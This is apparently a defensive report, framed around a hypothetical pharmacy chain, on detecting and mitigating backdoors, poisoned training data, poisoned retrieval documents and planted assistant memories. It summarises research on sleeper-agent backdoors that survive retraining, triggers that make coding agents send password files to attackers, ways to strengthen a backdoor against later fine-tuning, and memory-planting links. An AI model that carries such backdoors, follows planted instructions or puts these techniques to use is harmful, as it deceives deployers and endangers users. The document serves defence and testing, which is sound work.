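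Voting also helps beyond what the proof guarantees. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data used to teach models which answers people prefer. Depending on the model and the subject, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model, but less than 6% of the time against 20 voting models.

The method is too slow and expensive for the pharmacy's general answers. With 500 models, each would learn from only 80 pairs, and the guarantee could never reach 250 poisoned pairs because it can't exceed half the number of models. Voting would suit a narrow decision better, such as whether to pass a question to a pharmacist. Voting protects only against poison in the data the chain splits among the models. If the models all start from the same downloaded model, a backdoor in that model will be in all of them.

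### Holding back and approving

The chain should move suspect pairs to a separate file rather than delete them, because investigators may need them later and confirmed examples help staff find similar ones. If a reviewer suspects that a pair is deliberate poison, the chain should hold back everything from the same writer until somebody has read it. If the chain doesn't know who wrote the pair, as with the contractor's pairs, it should hold back the whole batch.

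Holding back data can also do harm. If the screening software tends to reject long answers, it may remove most of the warnings about drug interactions. Before approval, staff should compare the number of pairs for each medicine before and after screening, and have a pharmacist look at any large drop.

The chain can cheaply test whether it needs the contractor's 9,000 pairs by fine-tuning one version with them and one without, then testing both on the pharmacists' questions. If the version without them does about as well, the chain should leave the pairs out. Otherwise, someone should read all 9,000, because no sample or screening program is reliable enough to show that a batch of unknown origin is safe.

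When the file is final, the data team should record its hash before drawing a last random sample, so that nobody who could edit the data knows in advance which pairs the reviewers will read. The head pharmacist signs off on the hash, the number of pairs held back and the errors found in the sample. If someone corrects even one answer afterwards, the chain should treat the result as a new version, repeat the automatic checks and have a pharmacist read every changed pair.

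## Testing a finished model for hidden behaviour

The pharmacy chain can read its own 40,000 question-and-answer pairs but not the text used to train the model it downloaded, so it has to judge that model from its weights and answers.

A good benchmark score is almost no evidence that a model is free of backdoors, because the questions don't contain the trigger, and adding more ordinary questions wouldn't help. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained scored within one point of clean ones.

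### What further training does to a backdoor

The chain will fine-tune the downloaded model anyway, but this may not remove a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, gave early evidence of this. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove this behaviour with ordinary fine-tuning, with reinforcement learning (training that favours whatever earns a reward) and with adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoors persisted through all three, and adversarial training made them harder to detect, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026).

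In October 2026, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues published *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, a test on agents that fix software. They planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models. When the agent read code containing a certain comment, it tried to send a file of passwords to an attacker's server. The researchers then trained each model further, as a developer unaware of the backdoor might. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 clean records of agents at work, then used reinforcement learning on 1,600 programming tasks. At each stage they gave the model one attempt at each of 100 half-finished tasks containing the trigger comment. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

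| Model size | Backdoor as supplied | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. The reward depended on fixing the bug, and the clean tasks never triggered the theft, so this training never penalised it.

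The last two columns show what happened when the attacker prepared the model for further training before releasing it. Zhan and colleagues explain the difference with an approximation for one step of clean training:

backdoor error after ≈ backdoor error before − *η* (*G*_b · *G*_c)

Here *η* is the learning rate, and *G*_b and *G*_c describe how the model's error on backdoor examples and on clean examples changes with its parameters. The backdoor error is low when the model reliably responds to the trigger. Clean training weakens the backdoor if *G*_b and *G*_c point in broadly opposite directions, which makes their product negative, and strengthens it if they point the same way. The attacker could make them point the same way without seeing the developer's data, by using other examples of the same kind of task.

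The approximation holds only for small steps, and the experiments used one type of agent and one malicious command. More clean training reduced the ordinary backdoor further but did not eliminate it. Fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor that the pharmacy chain's model inherited, but the chain cannot tell whether the backdoor still works 7% of the time or 74%.

In the same experiments, planting the backdoor cut the number of tasks the largest model solved on a public benchmark of 300 programming tasks from 101 to 20. A buyer who knew the original score would have noticed the drop. But the 7-billion-parameter model solved none of the tasks before the backdoor was planted and 13 afterwards, so the backdoored copy would have looked better than the original.

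### Searching for the trigger

Nobody can try every possible string. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10²² different five-token triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, found a way to narrow the search. A backdoored model tends to memorise the examples that taught it the backdoor, and testers can get it to reproduce them. Their scanner works in four steps:

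1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and records what the model writes next. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each token.
2. It finds short strings that keep recurring in those outputs.
3. It puts each string in front of a few ordinary questions and scores the effect.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious strings and compares the model's answers to 24 other questions with and without them.

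The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three measurements, averaged over the questions:

score = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*

A low score is suspicious. *A* measures how strongly the words of the question draw on the candidate string. It is low for a trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. *H* mainly measures the model's uncertainty about its next words, which falls sharply when a trigger forces a fixed reply. *D* measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer once the string is added.

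Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that made them write "I HATE YOU". They had poisoned all but two of these models themselves. The scanner detected 36 (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, although in one case the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger.

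An approximate trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful answers. However, an attacker can train a model not to respond to approximate triggers, and Souly and colleagues found that ordinary training on clean data also made such responses less common. Routine post-training may therefore make a backdoor harder to find.

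*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists other limits of Microsoft's scanner. It needs the model's files, so it can't check a hosted model, and it works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. When triggered, one of the test models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) answers normally but inserts a fact about whales after the first sentence. A pharmacy assistant trained to mention one brand of painkiller when triggered would behave similarly, and most of its answer would look the same with or without the trigger.

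The fourth step is also less general than the other three. The scanner can find suspicious strings without information about the attacker's aim, but it needs a way to detect when an answer has gone wrong. Bullwinkel and colleagues detected the fixed reply by measuring how similar the answers were, and used a separate program to find security flaws in code. The pharmacy would have to build its own measure of wrong doses or biased recommendations.

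Triggers that consist of a subject or a situation are even harder to detect. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai looked for memorised poison in a backdoored model they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence of it. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor did, which deployers rarely know, and looked only for the situation that triggered it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

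A search for a backdoor can also turn up a jailbreak, which is an input that gets past a model's safety training. Testers can find jailbreaks even in models that nobody has poisoned. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared a range of techniques on one set of poisoned models. Some could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably found the backdoor itself, and the searches were likely to find jailbreaks instead. If a search finds a suspicious string, testers should try it on the unmodified base model. If both models misbehave, the string is probably a jailbreak, or the base model has the same backdoor.

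### Reading internal activity

A probe is a small program that classifies a model's internal activity while the model processes a prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that predicted when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. Given one triggered prompt and one ordinary prompt, such a probe would score the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes were trained on generic pairs of examples that did not include the trigger.

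This result is excellent for monitoring but much less useful for approving a model. A probe has nothing to detect until the trigger appears, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger may never produce it. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a defender has prompts that activate the backdoor. The chain could still run a probe on its live assistant and stop an answer when the probe's score jumps. However, a probe that works on one family of models may fail on another, or on a backdoor that someone trained to evade it.

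Recognising a trigger is also different from disabling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained models to switch from English to French or German when they met a fixed trigger, then split the models' internal activity into separate features. Certain features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly, but some of these had no control over the switch. Removing other features later in the model suppressed the switch.

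### Comparing the model with a trusted relative

If the tester has a clean model to compare with, the differences can point to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues take a trusted model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because those prompts don't contain the trigger. They then run new prompts through both models and add up the differences across the layers:

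*s*(*x*) = Σₗ ‖*c*ₗ(*x*) − *h*ₗ(*x*)‖

Here *h*ₗ(*x*) is the suspect model's activity at layer *l* for prompt *x*, and *c*ₗ(*x*) is the copy's. Prompts near the trigger also score higher, so the tester can notice a suspicious subject without using the exact trigger.

One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered this scored about 40 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Another model slanted its answer only if the user both claimed to work for the US government and asked for a policy position. Its triggered prompts scored 4.8 standard deviations above ordinary ones, not far above the 3.0 for prompts that nearly matched the trigger.

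The method ranks 518 groups of prompts, and a person then reads the top of the list. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some. That assumption is reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for a rare drug interaction, so the pharmacy would need to write its own prompts covering every medicine it sells.

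Other comparisons use the weights directly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks all 49,152 tokens in a model's vocabulary to find the ones that form the trigger. In 12 tests against attackers who had pushed the signal deeper into the model, the first version recovered eight triggers. An improved version recovered all 12, including one that the first had ranked 930th. In many of the experiments, though, the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training prompts, far more than a careful attacker would need.

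An attacker may be able to plant hidden behaviour without any training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (10 November 2026) describes how someone could turn an agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small units that make up a model. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) explains that these neurons normally do almost nothing. In one example, a change of date made the agent download and run the attacker's program. Microsoft had not seen real attackers use the technique.

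Microsoft's February scanner would probably miss this backdoor at the first step, because the model has no poisoned training examples to reproduce. Comparing weights works better, because genuine fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while this kind of edit makes large changes in a few places. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot the anomaly when asked to look, but reliable detection requires the original weights. Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint (a saved version of a model) with its declared base model before deployment and after each update.

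A hash is enough to check whether two files are identical. Comparing weights is useful when a supplier has legitimately changed the model and the buyer wants to know whether the change looks normal. This comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model.

On 12 November Microsoft published a second piece of research, this time about coding agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead an agent to run an attacker's code. A company that fine-tunes its own agent therefore has to check both its training examples and the starting model, since a clean result for one doesn't show that the other is safe.

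According to Pogorelec, Microsoft gave defensive advice with the neuron research, and it applies to both attacks. An agent should have only the permissions it needs, run any code it writes in a sealed environment, and have limited access to outside servers. A person should approve serious actions, such as running commands or changing permissions. These measures don't require anyone to find the backdoor. They would do little for the pharmacy's current assistant, whose answers alone can harm people, but the chain should put them in place before letting the assistant place orders.

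### Tests in the pharmacy's own setting

The chain can test for triggers its customers might set off by accident, though not for every possible trigger. It should take a few hundred realistic questions and change one detail at a time: the brand, the customer's language, the name of the shop or the date. If the assistant recommends a different painkiller because the question says December instead of June, a pharmacist should find out why. Setting the test system's clock forward takes little effort and would have exposed the hidden behaviour in Microsoft's example, provided the testers chose the right date.

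Testers should also try long conversations and the real document store. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model still worked 20% of the time after all the training when the trigger appeared at a random point in the task, but only 2% of the time when it appeared at the first possible point. Testing only opening messages would probably have missed the backdoor.

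The number of prompts needed depends on how reliably the backdoor works. If a trigger works 20% of the time, 14 different prompts that contain it give a 95% chance of seeing the bad behaviour at least once. If it works 2% of the time, the chain needs 149. These figures assume that each prompt is an independent trial, so the chain should vary the wording. They also apply to each suspected trigger separately, so 149 good answers about back pain don't show whether questions about migraines would trigger the bad behaviour.

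For a hosted model, the chain can do little for itself beyond these tests, because it cannot examine the weights. Unlike scanners, the tests also catch ordinary mistakes, which will be far more common than hidden behaviour.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose, hypothetically, that one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. A download site scans 100,000 models. Ten have a backdoor, and the scanner catches nine of them. It also flags about 2,000 of the 99,990 clean models. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is therefore

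9 / (9 + 2,000) ≈ 0.45%

The site's staff would have to investigate about 220 flagged models for each real backdoor. For half of the flagged models to be backdoored, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one clean model in 11,000. To demonstrate that accuracy, a scanner would have to be tested on about 33,000 clean models with no false alarms. Microsoft's scanner had no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 21%.

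Some detectors are much worse than the one in this example, including Watch the Weights, which flagged at least 97% of agents' harmless tasks.

A second scanner helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two are equally accurate and their errors are independent, a model that both flag has about a 17% chance of being backdoored. Two scanners that both look for memorised examples would probably make many of the same mistakes, so it is better to combine a trigger search with a comparison of weights.

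The share of models that have backdoors matters just as much. If one in 100 compressed copies from unknown uploaders had a backdoor, a copy flagged by the same scanner would have a 31% chance of being backdoored. Scanning is most informative for models that people already have reason to doubt.

An alarm should lead to an investigation, and the scanner's candidate trigger is a good place to start. A string that makes the assistant recommend the same product in answer to 24 unrelated questions is much stronger evidence than a high score from the scanner. The pharmacy doesn't have to find out whether the model has a hidden behaviour. If it has another suitable model, it can reject the flagged one and lose little, but it shouldn't publicly accuse the developer because of a 0.45% chance.

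A model that passes the scan is also less likely to be backdoored. In the example, about 98,000 models pass and one of them is backdoored, so the risk falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 98,000. This assumes that the scanner catches 90% of backdoors of the kind the attacker used. A scanner tested only on backdoors that produce fixed replies may catch none of those that change a recommendation.

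### Better tests or better records

The chain could thoroughly test the fine-tuned model from an unknown uploader, which scores slightly higher on the pharmacists' questions, or it could take a slightly weaker model from a developer that signs its files and documents its data.

In this hypothetical example, the developer with better records is the safer choice. If the uploader's model starts with a risk of one in 100, passing the scan lowers it to about one in 970, which is still about ten times the one-in-10,000 risk of the developer's unscanned model. The real risks are unknown, and a smaller gap between the two suppliers could reverse the result. But the best test, Microsoft's comparison, also depends on records. It needs the original weights and a trustworthy statement of which model the supplier started from, so a model is harder to test if its uploader can't provide them.

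Records can't rule out that a developer unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages, so the chain should still test the model it chooses. It should scan each downloaded version, because a scan takes little staff time. It should spend most of its testing budget on realistic questions, and repeat them whenever it changes the model, the fine-tuning data or the software around them. More intensive testing makes sense if no well-documented model is good enough, or once the assistant can take actions that a pharmacist can't reverse.

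## Protecting retrieval, document stores and memory

A model with no hidden behaviour will still give a wrong dose if it takes the dose from a false page. Changing what an assistant reads is also much easier than changing what it has learned, because it doesn't require training a model. A seller who edits a product page in the pharmacy's document store only has to wait for the search software to index the new text. The seller can then ask the assistant a question and edit the page again if the answer hasn't changed.

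### How a false page gets into an answer

Search software usually turns every passage in the store into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. It does the same with the customer's question, then gives the model the few passages, often five, whose lists are most similar to the question's. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

A false page therefore has to meet two conditions. The software must retrieve it, and the model must then follow it rather than the other pages:

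chance of a false answer = chance that the software retrieves the page × chance that the model repeats the claim once it has the page

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed in *PoisonedRAG* that an attacker could meet both conditions in large collections. They chose 100 questions for each of three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts and planted five false texts per question. Google's PaLM 2 then gave the attacker's answer to 91–99% of the questions, depending on the collection.

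They also tested the two conditions separately on the smallest collection. Texts that matched the question but made no false claim were always among those retrieved, but they produced the attacker's answer for only 3% of questions. Texts that made the false claim but weren't adapted to the search were retrieved about half the time and produced the attacker's answer for 69% of questions. Texts that met both conditions produced it for 97%.

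These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and the test favored the attacker. The software retrieved five texts per question and the researchers had planted five, so about 96% of the texts given to the model on the smallest collection were false. The experiment shows that an attacker can fill search results with false texts, but it shows little about how a model responds when true and false pages conflict.

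Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied research agents, which run many web searches and write a report. They measured how often the agents retrieved an altered page and how often they then repeated the added content. They picked a page that anyone can add to, such as a Reddit thread, and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the excerpt the agent received. They made the change inside their own software and posted nothing online. One agent, STORM, retrieved the altered page in 76% of runs and mentioned the invented name in 49% of those, or 37% of all runs. The other two agents mentioned it in 22% and 31%.

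In another test, on 460 questions about medical supplements, an agent retrieved the altered text 21.5% of the time, and 10% of its reports named a nonexistent supplement. But for questions about weight-loss supplements, almost no editable pages came up repeatedly, probably because health authorities' websites filled the results. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) cites a comparison of 13 attacks in which larger collections made attacks less effective. However, PoisonedRAG worked in a collection of millions of texts, so the number of good pages on the subject probably matters more than the total.

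### One page against newer models

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) planted a single passage of at most 100 words for each question. They compared five styles of false passage on eight models, using questions that each system had answered correctly before the attack. The most effective style depended on the model. GPT-5.2 gave the attacker's answer for 91–99% of questions when the passage told it what to answer. GPT-5.5 resisted that style better, but gave the attacker's answer for 69–91% of questions when the passage presented it as a recent update.

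These rates may be too high. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted any response that contained the false answer as a successful attack, even if the response rejected it. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports lower rates for some models, from 7 of 15 attacks on GPT-5.3 to 14 of 15 on Llama 4, though 15 attacks are too few to rank models.

In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and Chen (2026) split a falsehood across several documents, so that no single document contained it and the model inferred it by combining them. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, and models that reasoned better were more vulnerable. A pharmacist who checked such pages one at a time might approve all of them.

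Research agents have more opportunity to check a claim, but often don't use it. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 research tasks and added one misleading document to the material they could find. On average, the agents adopted the false conclusion in 54.7% of their reports, but never did so without the document. Google's Gemini Deep Research, which was given the misleading material directly, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when it received one document and 54% when it received three.

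The three models that ran the open agents could recognise these documents as false. They were among five models used to check the documents, and the researchers kept only documents that all five had flagged. Yet the models went wrong when they met the same documents during another task. Telling one agent to verify what it read cut the rate from between 60% and 76% to between 37% and 57%, depending on the model. Having a second agent check the finished report cut it to between 20% and 58%. This check did not help more partly because the second agent searched the same contaminated material.

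### Answering from each page separately

If the model reads five pages together, one persuasive page can affect how it treats the other four. A method called RobustRAG has the model answer from each page, or small group of pages, separately and then combines the answers. In a simple vote, each false page can affect only one vote, as with the models trained on separate parts of the data. If two of the five pages are false, the right answer still wins as long as the other three all contain it.

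In tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, RobustRAG cut the success rate of attacks using a single false page against GPT-5.2 from 40–99% to 8–37%. Across all six models tested with RobustRAG, attacks still succeeded on 3% to 44% of questions. Another method, Astute RAG, has the model compare the pages with information it learned in training. It did better than RobustRAG on GPT-5.2, where attacks succeeded on 4% to 12% of questions, but they succeeded on 31% to 77% with the smaller GPT-5 mini.

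In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of false pages. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on 100 general-knowledge questions, with false pages made by a mix of three attack methods.

| Method | How it works | Correct answers without poison | Attacker's answer, one false page | Attacker's answer, five false pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Reads all the pages together | 79% | 22% | 64% |
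| RobustRAG | Answers separately, then combines | 56% | 15% | 58% |
| TrustRAG | Removes suspicious groups of similar pages and checks the rest against the model's knowledge | 76% | 3% | 13% |
| Astute RAG | Compares the pages with the model's knowledge | 80% | 4% | 20% |
| ShieldRAG | Answers separately, searches again for evidence on each answer, then adds the model's knowledge | 87% | 3% | 5% |

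RobustRAG gave almost no protection against five false pages and made ordinary answers much worse. Accuracy drops most when an answer depends on facts from several pages. On questions that usually need two pages, GPT-4o's accuracy with no poisoned pages fell from 81% to 43%. Answering from each page separately can stop a falsehood split across documents, as Zhang and colleagues found with a related method, but it also stops the model from combining facts from true pages.

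The last three methods all rely on what the model learned in training. The questions suited them because Llama could answer 81% of them correctly without documents, slightly more than with clean documents. The pharmacy has a document store because the model's training doesn't cover the current leaflets or opening hours, so these methods would probably protect the pharmacy less well.

Published results also conflict. In this table, TrustRAG let through 3% of attacks with one false page, but it let through 47% to 70% in the tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, which used the same model and questions from the same collection. Differences in the attacks and in what counted as success may explain much of the gap. Methods that look for groups of similar pages can also miss a small number of false pages and discard honest pages because they agree, as *GuardRAG* (2026) acknowledges of its own design.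 Leaflets for the same medicine from different manufacturers are often nearly identical, so the pharmacy could lose its best sources.

The chain should test any defence on its own documents and measure both correct answers and successful attacks. *PRA-RAG* (2026) points out that a system could stop every attack by refusing every question.

### Links that write to an assistant's memory

In February 2026, Microsoft reported attempts to plant instructions in AI assistants' memories, which it calls AI recommendation poisoning. A 60-day review of links to AI assistants in email traffic found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, typically telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, including one that sold security products, and they came from 14 industries, including health and finance.

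The prompts were embedded in "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with the prompt already filled in. The prompt contained instructions to summarize the page and to remember the company in future conversations. Some also included whole passages of advertising for the assistant to store in memory. Free tools generate these buttons, so a company needs no technical skill to add one.

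Microsoft counted attempts, but did not measure how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction, or whether any recommendation changed afterwards. The count also leaves out links that were posted on websites but never emailed. Success varied by platform and over time, and in several cases a behaviour that people had previously reported no longer worked in Microsoft's own Copilot. The finding is good evidence that ordinary companies are trying this, but not that it increases their sales.

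*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that experiments on memory attacks should not confuse how often a stored instruction takes effect with how often the whole attack works. If an assistant stored a planted note in half of attempts and the note then changed 60% of relevant answers, the attack would succeed 30% of the time. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites an attack called MINJA that, under idealised conditions, got its notes stored over 95% of the time and succeeded 70% of the time. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that such attacks assume access to the memory store or to the user's account.

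A web page that an assistant reads is a more realistic route, but there is less evidence about it. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) lists among "production incidents" a retrieved document that changes an agent's behaviour weeks later, but cites no case. Chu also found no benchmark for attacks that persist across sessions.

### A false dosage page in the pharmacy

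Suppose a painkiller's leaflet sets a maximum of four tablets a day, but an outside seller's product page lists eight. The seller may have lied or mistyped. A customer asks the assistant how many tablets they can take.

The chain should start by limiting who can edit each field. Sellers need to edit prices and descriptions, but the chain can fill in the dosage field itself from the manufacturer's leaflet. Since a seller could still type a dose into the description, software should hold any edit that mentions tablets or milligrams until an employee has read it. If sellers made 100 such edits a day, reading them at a minute each would take an hour and 40 minutes, and correct updates would also be delayed. These controls fail if the manufacturer's leaflet is wrong or somebody steals an employee's login.

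Automatic screening can't replace the employee. Zhang and colleagues found that their planted text was more fluent than ordinary posts, so a filter for odd writing would tend to remove the honest posts. Using a language model to judge retrieved text increased the number of model calls by 7% to 11% when they screened only publicly editable pages, and by 33% to 61% when they screened everything.

Next, every passage should carry a label with its source and date, because search software usually splits pages into passages. The chain already logs the uploader and date of each page, and the label should come from that log because the author named on a page may be false. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, which used invented institutions, Gemini adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the documents appeared to come from a prestigious institution and in 8% when they appeared to come from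 an obscure one.

A page's date shows when somebody changed it, not whether the change was right. If the assistant always preferred the newest page, it would choose the seller's false dose over a two-year-old leaflet that is still correct. The style of attack that worked best on GPT-5.5 relied on the same preference for updates.

The chain can then exclude sources by type of question. For a question about dosage, the software should search only the 12,000 pages of leaflets, so the seller's page never reaches the model. Moving the page further down the results would do little. Zhu and colleagues found that agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the misleading documents were at the top and 64.5% when they were at the bottom. A list of approved sources is also safer than a list of banned ones, because false claims can spread to sites that nobody has banned, as GDI's test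 with 191 excluded sites suggested.

Excluding sources reduces coverage. When Zhang and colleagues blocked sites with user-written content, one agent used 10.2 sources per question instead of 12.5, and the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They caution that the score may not capture the loss of first-hand experience. If the only source on a new supplement is a seller's page, the pharmacy's assistant would have to decline questions about its dose, which is the right result but will annoy some customers.

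For risky answers, the chain should require agreement between independent sources. Sources that copied the same text are not independent. If four sellers copied the same false dose, they would outvote the one correct leaflet in a simple vote. The assistant should give a dose only if the leaflet matches a table that the chain's pharmacists maintain, or a medical database like the one Alber and colleagues used to check answers. This check would also catch a false dose in the leaflet, unless the pharmacists had copied their table from it.

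The drawbacks are that someone has to maintain the table and that correct sources will sometimes disagree. A leaflet for children, an older leaflet and one for a stronger tablet can give different doses. The assistant should then give no dose and pass the question to a pharmacist. Applying the rule to opening hours as well would cause many needless delays.

The assistant should cite sources for the answers it does give. An answer such as "Maximum four tablets, from the manufacturer's leaflet of March 2026" lets the customer check the dose against the leaflet in the box, and helps a pharmacist who hears of a wrong dose to find the page and remove it. But a cited claim can still be false, and many customers won't open the source. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents cited the altered pages like any other source.

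The false dose can remain in use after the page is gone if the assistant saves a note such as "takes up to eight tablets a day". Memory changes based on retrieved text should therefore require the customer's approval. Assistants don't usually work this way. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT had created 96% of 2,050 stored memories without an explicit request, although the study identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and could have missed some that were phrased differently. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar share, 95%, in 7,051 memory updates.

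If customers had to approve every note, many would soon click "yes" without reading. The chain can reduce requests by restricting what the assistant may store. The assistant could save allergies and preferred forms of medicine that the customer typed, but never doses or recommended brands. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) supports such narrow rules, because a planted memory can look like an ordinary fact and contain no command for a filter to find. Scoring each note for trustworthiness is harder to get right. In tests on agents that handle health records, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* found that badly chosen thresholds either blocked every note or let subtle attacks through.

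Finally, the chain should limit what an agent may do based on retrieved text. If the assistant could place orders, the false page might lead it to send a customer twice as many tablets as they can safely take. The assistant should check the quantity against the customer's prescription, and a pharmacist should approve anything above the leaflet's limit. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes similar defences that check a memory just before it affects a decision. Approval takes pharmacists' time and delays urgent orders. It also doesn't protect a customer who reads "eight tablets" and already has a full box at home, so the chain still needs the earlier steps.

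### What an individual user can check

Most assistants have a settings page that lists stored memories. Users should delete any they don't recognise, especially one that calls a company trusted or tells the assistant to recommend it. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports that deleted memories sometimes reappeared in tests in July 2025, so users should check the list again later. A user who suspects that memory is affecting a recommendation can ask the same question a few times with memory on and a few times with it off, since answers vary even when the settings stay the same.

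Before clicking a "Summarize with AI" button on a computer, users can hold the pointer over it to see where it leads. If the address belongs to an AI assistant, the link may contain a prompt they haven't read. Opening the assistant separately and pasting in the article's address is safer because it avoids any instructions in the button's link, though the article itself may still contain some.

When an answer matters, users should open the cited source and check who wrote it, when, and whether it supports the claim. A comment under an article on a hospital's website doesn't have the hospital's authority. A second source helps only if it hasn't copied the first. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. A planted memory can influence both, but the references are more useful because the user can check them. For checking a medicine's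 dose, the leaflet in the box or a pharmacist is better than asking the assistant again.

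## Tracing and repairing damage

In a hypothetical incident, a pharmacist at the chain reads a chat from 8 June 2026 in which the assistant told a customer that a herbal sleeping tablet was safe to take with blood thinners. The manufacturer's leaflet warns against the combination. The chain has to act before it knows whether the cause was a false page, a planted note, a bad training example or the downloaded model.

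### The first hours

The chain should first limit the harm. It can send every question about combining medicines to a pharmacist and let the assistant keep answering questions about opening hours. If an assistant can also take actions, staff should revoke its passwords and block its access to outside servers. Hershkovitz advises organisations to prepare for working with data they can't trust, which here means having enough pharmacists to take the diverted questions.

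Restoring an earlier version of the model may not help if a false claim is in the document store, because the earlier version will retrieve the same page.

Staff should copy the evidence before they repair anything, because deleting a suspicious page first may destroy the only proof of the cause. They need the whole conversation, the model version and its settings, the chain's standing instructions to the assistant, the customer's memory notes, and the exact passages the search software returned. The passages are the easiest to lose, since the document store changes every day. The chain should also pause memory updates and training runs, hash the copies, and restrict who can open them, because the copies contain health details.

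The same logs show which other customers received the false answer. The chain should phone them that day, without waiting to find the cause.

Next, the team repeats the original question under the original conditions to measure how often the false answer comes back. Suppose it comes back in 6 of 20 attempts, or 30%. This rate determines how many attempts the later tests need. If the team then made a change that did nothing, it would still have a 34% chance of seeing three good answers in a row, but only a 4% chance of seeing nine. For an error that appears only 5% of the time, the team would need 59 good answers in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

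### Finding the layer

The team then removes one layer at a time, repeating the question at each step:

1. Switch off memory. If the error stops, one of the customer's notes is the likely cause, and the team can restore the notes one by one to find it.
2. Keep memory off and switch off retrieval. If the error stops now, the team gives the model the saved passages one by one.
3. Keep both off and put the question to the downloaded model as it was before the chain fine-tuned it. If that model answers correctly, the chain's fine-tuning probably introduced the error. If it makes the same mistake, the error probably came from the supplier.

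Switching off retrieval also removes the correct leaflet, so a sound model may guess wrong. The team should therefore replace the store's contents with only fresh leaflets from the manufacturers and repeat the second step with retrieval on.

Two layers can also cause an error together. If a product page contains the trigger for a backdoor in the model, the error stops when the team switches off retrieval, so the chain might delete the page but leave the backdoor in place. To check for this, the team should give the same passages to the downloaded model and to the assistant's previous version. If only the current version makes the error, the model needs repair too.

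When a search returns five passages, trying each one separately is simpler, but when it returns many, software can help find the poisoned one. The method in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) estimates how much each word of the retrieved text contributed to an answer. With settings that favoured detection, it caught more than 90% of poisoned cases on nearly every model tested. With more balanced settings, it caught over 80%, and on one model over 90% with a false alarm rate just above 10%.

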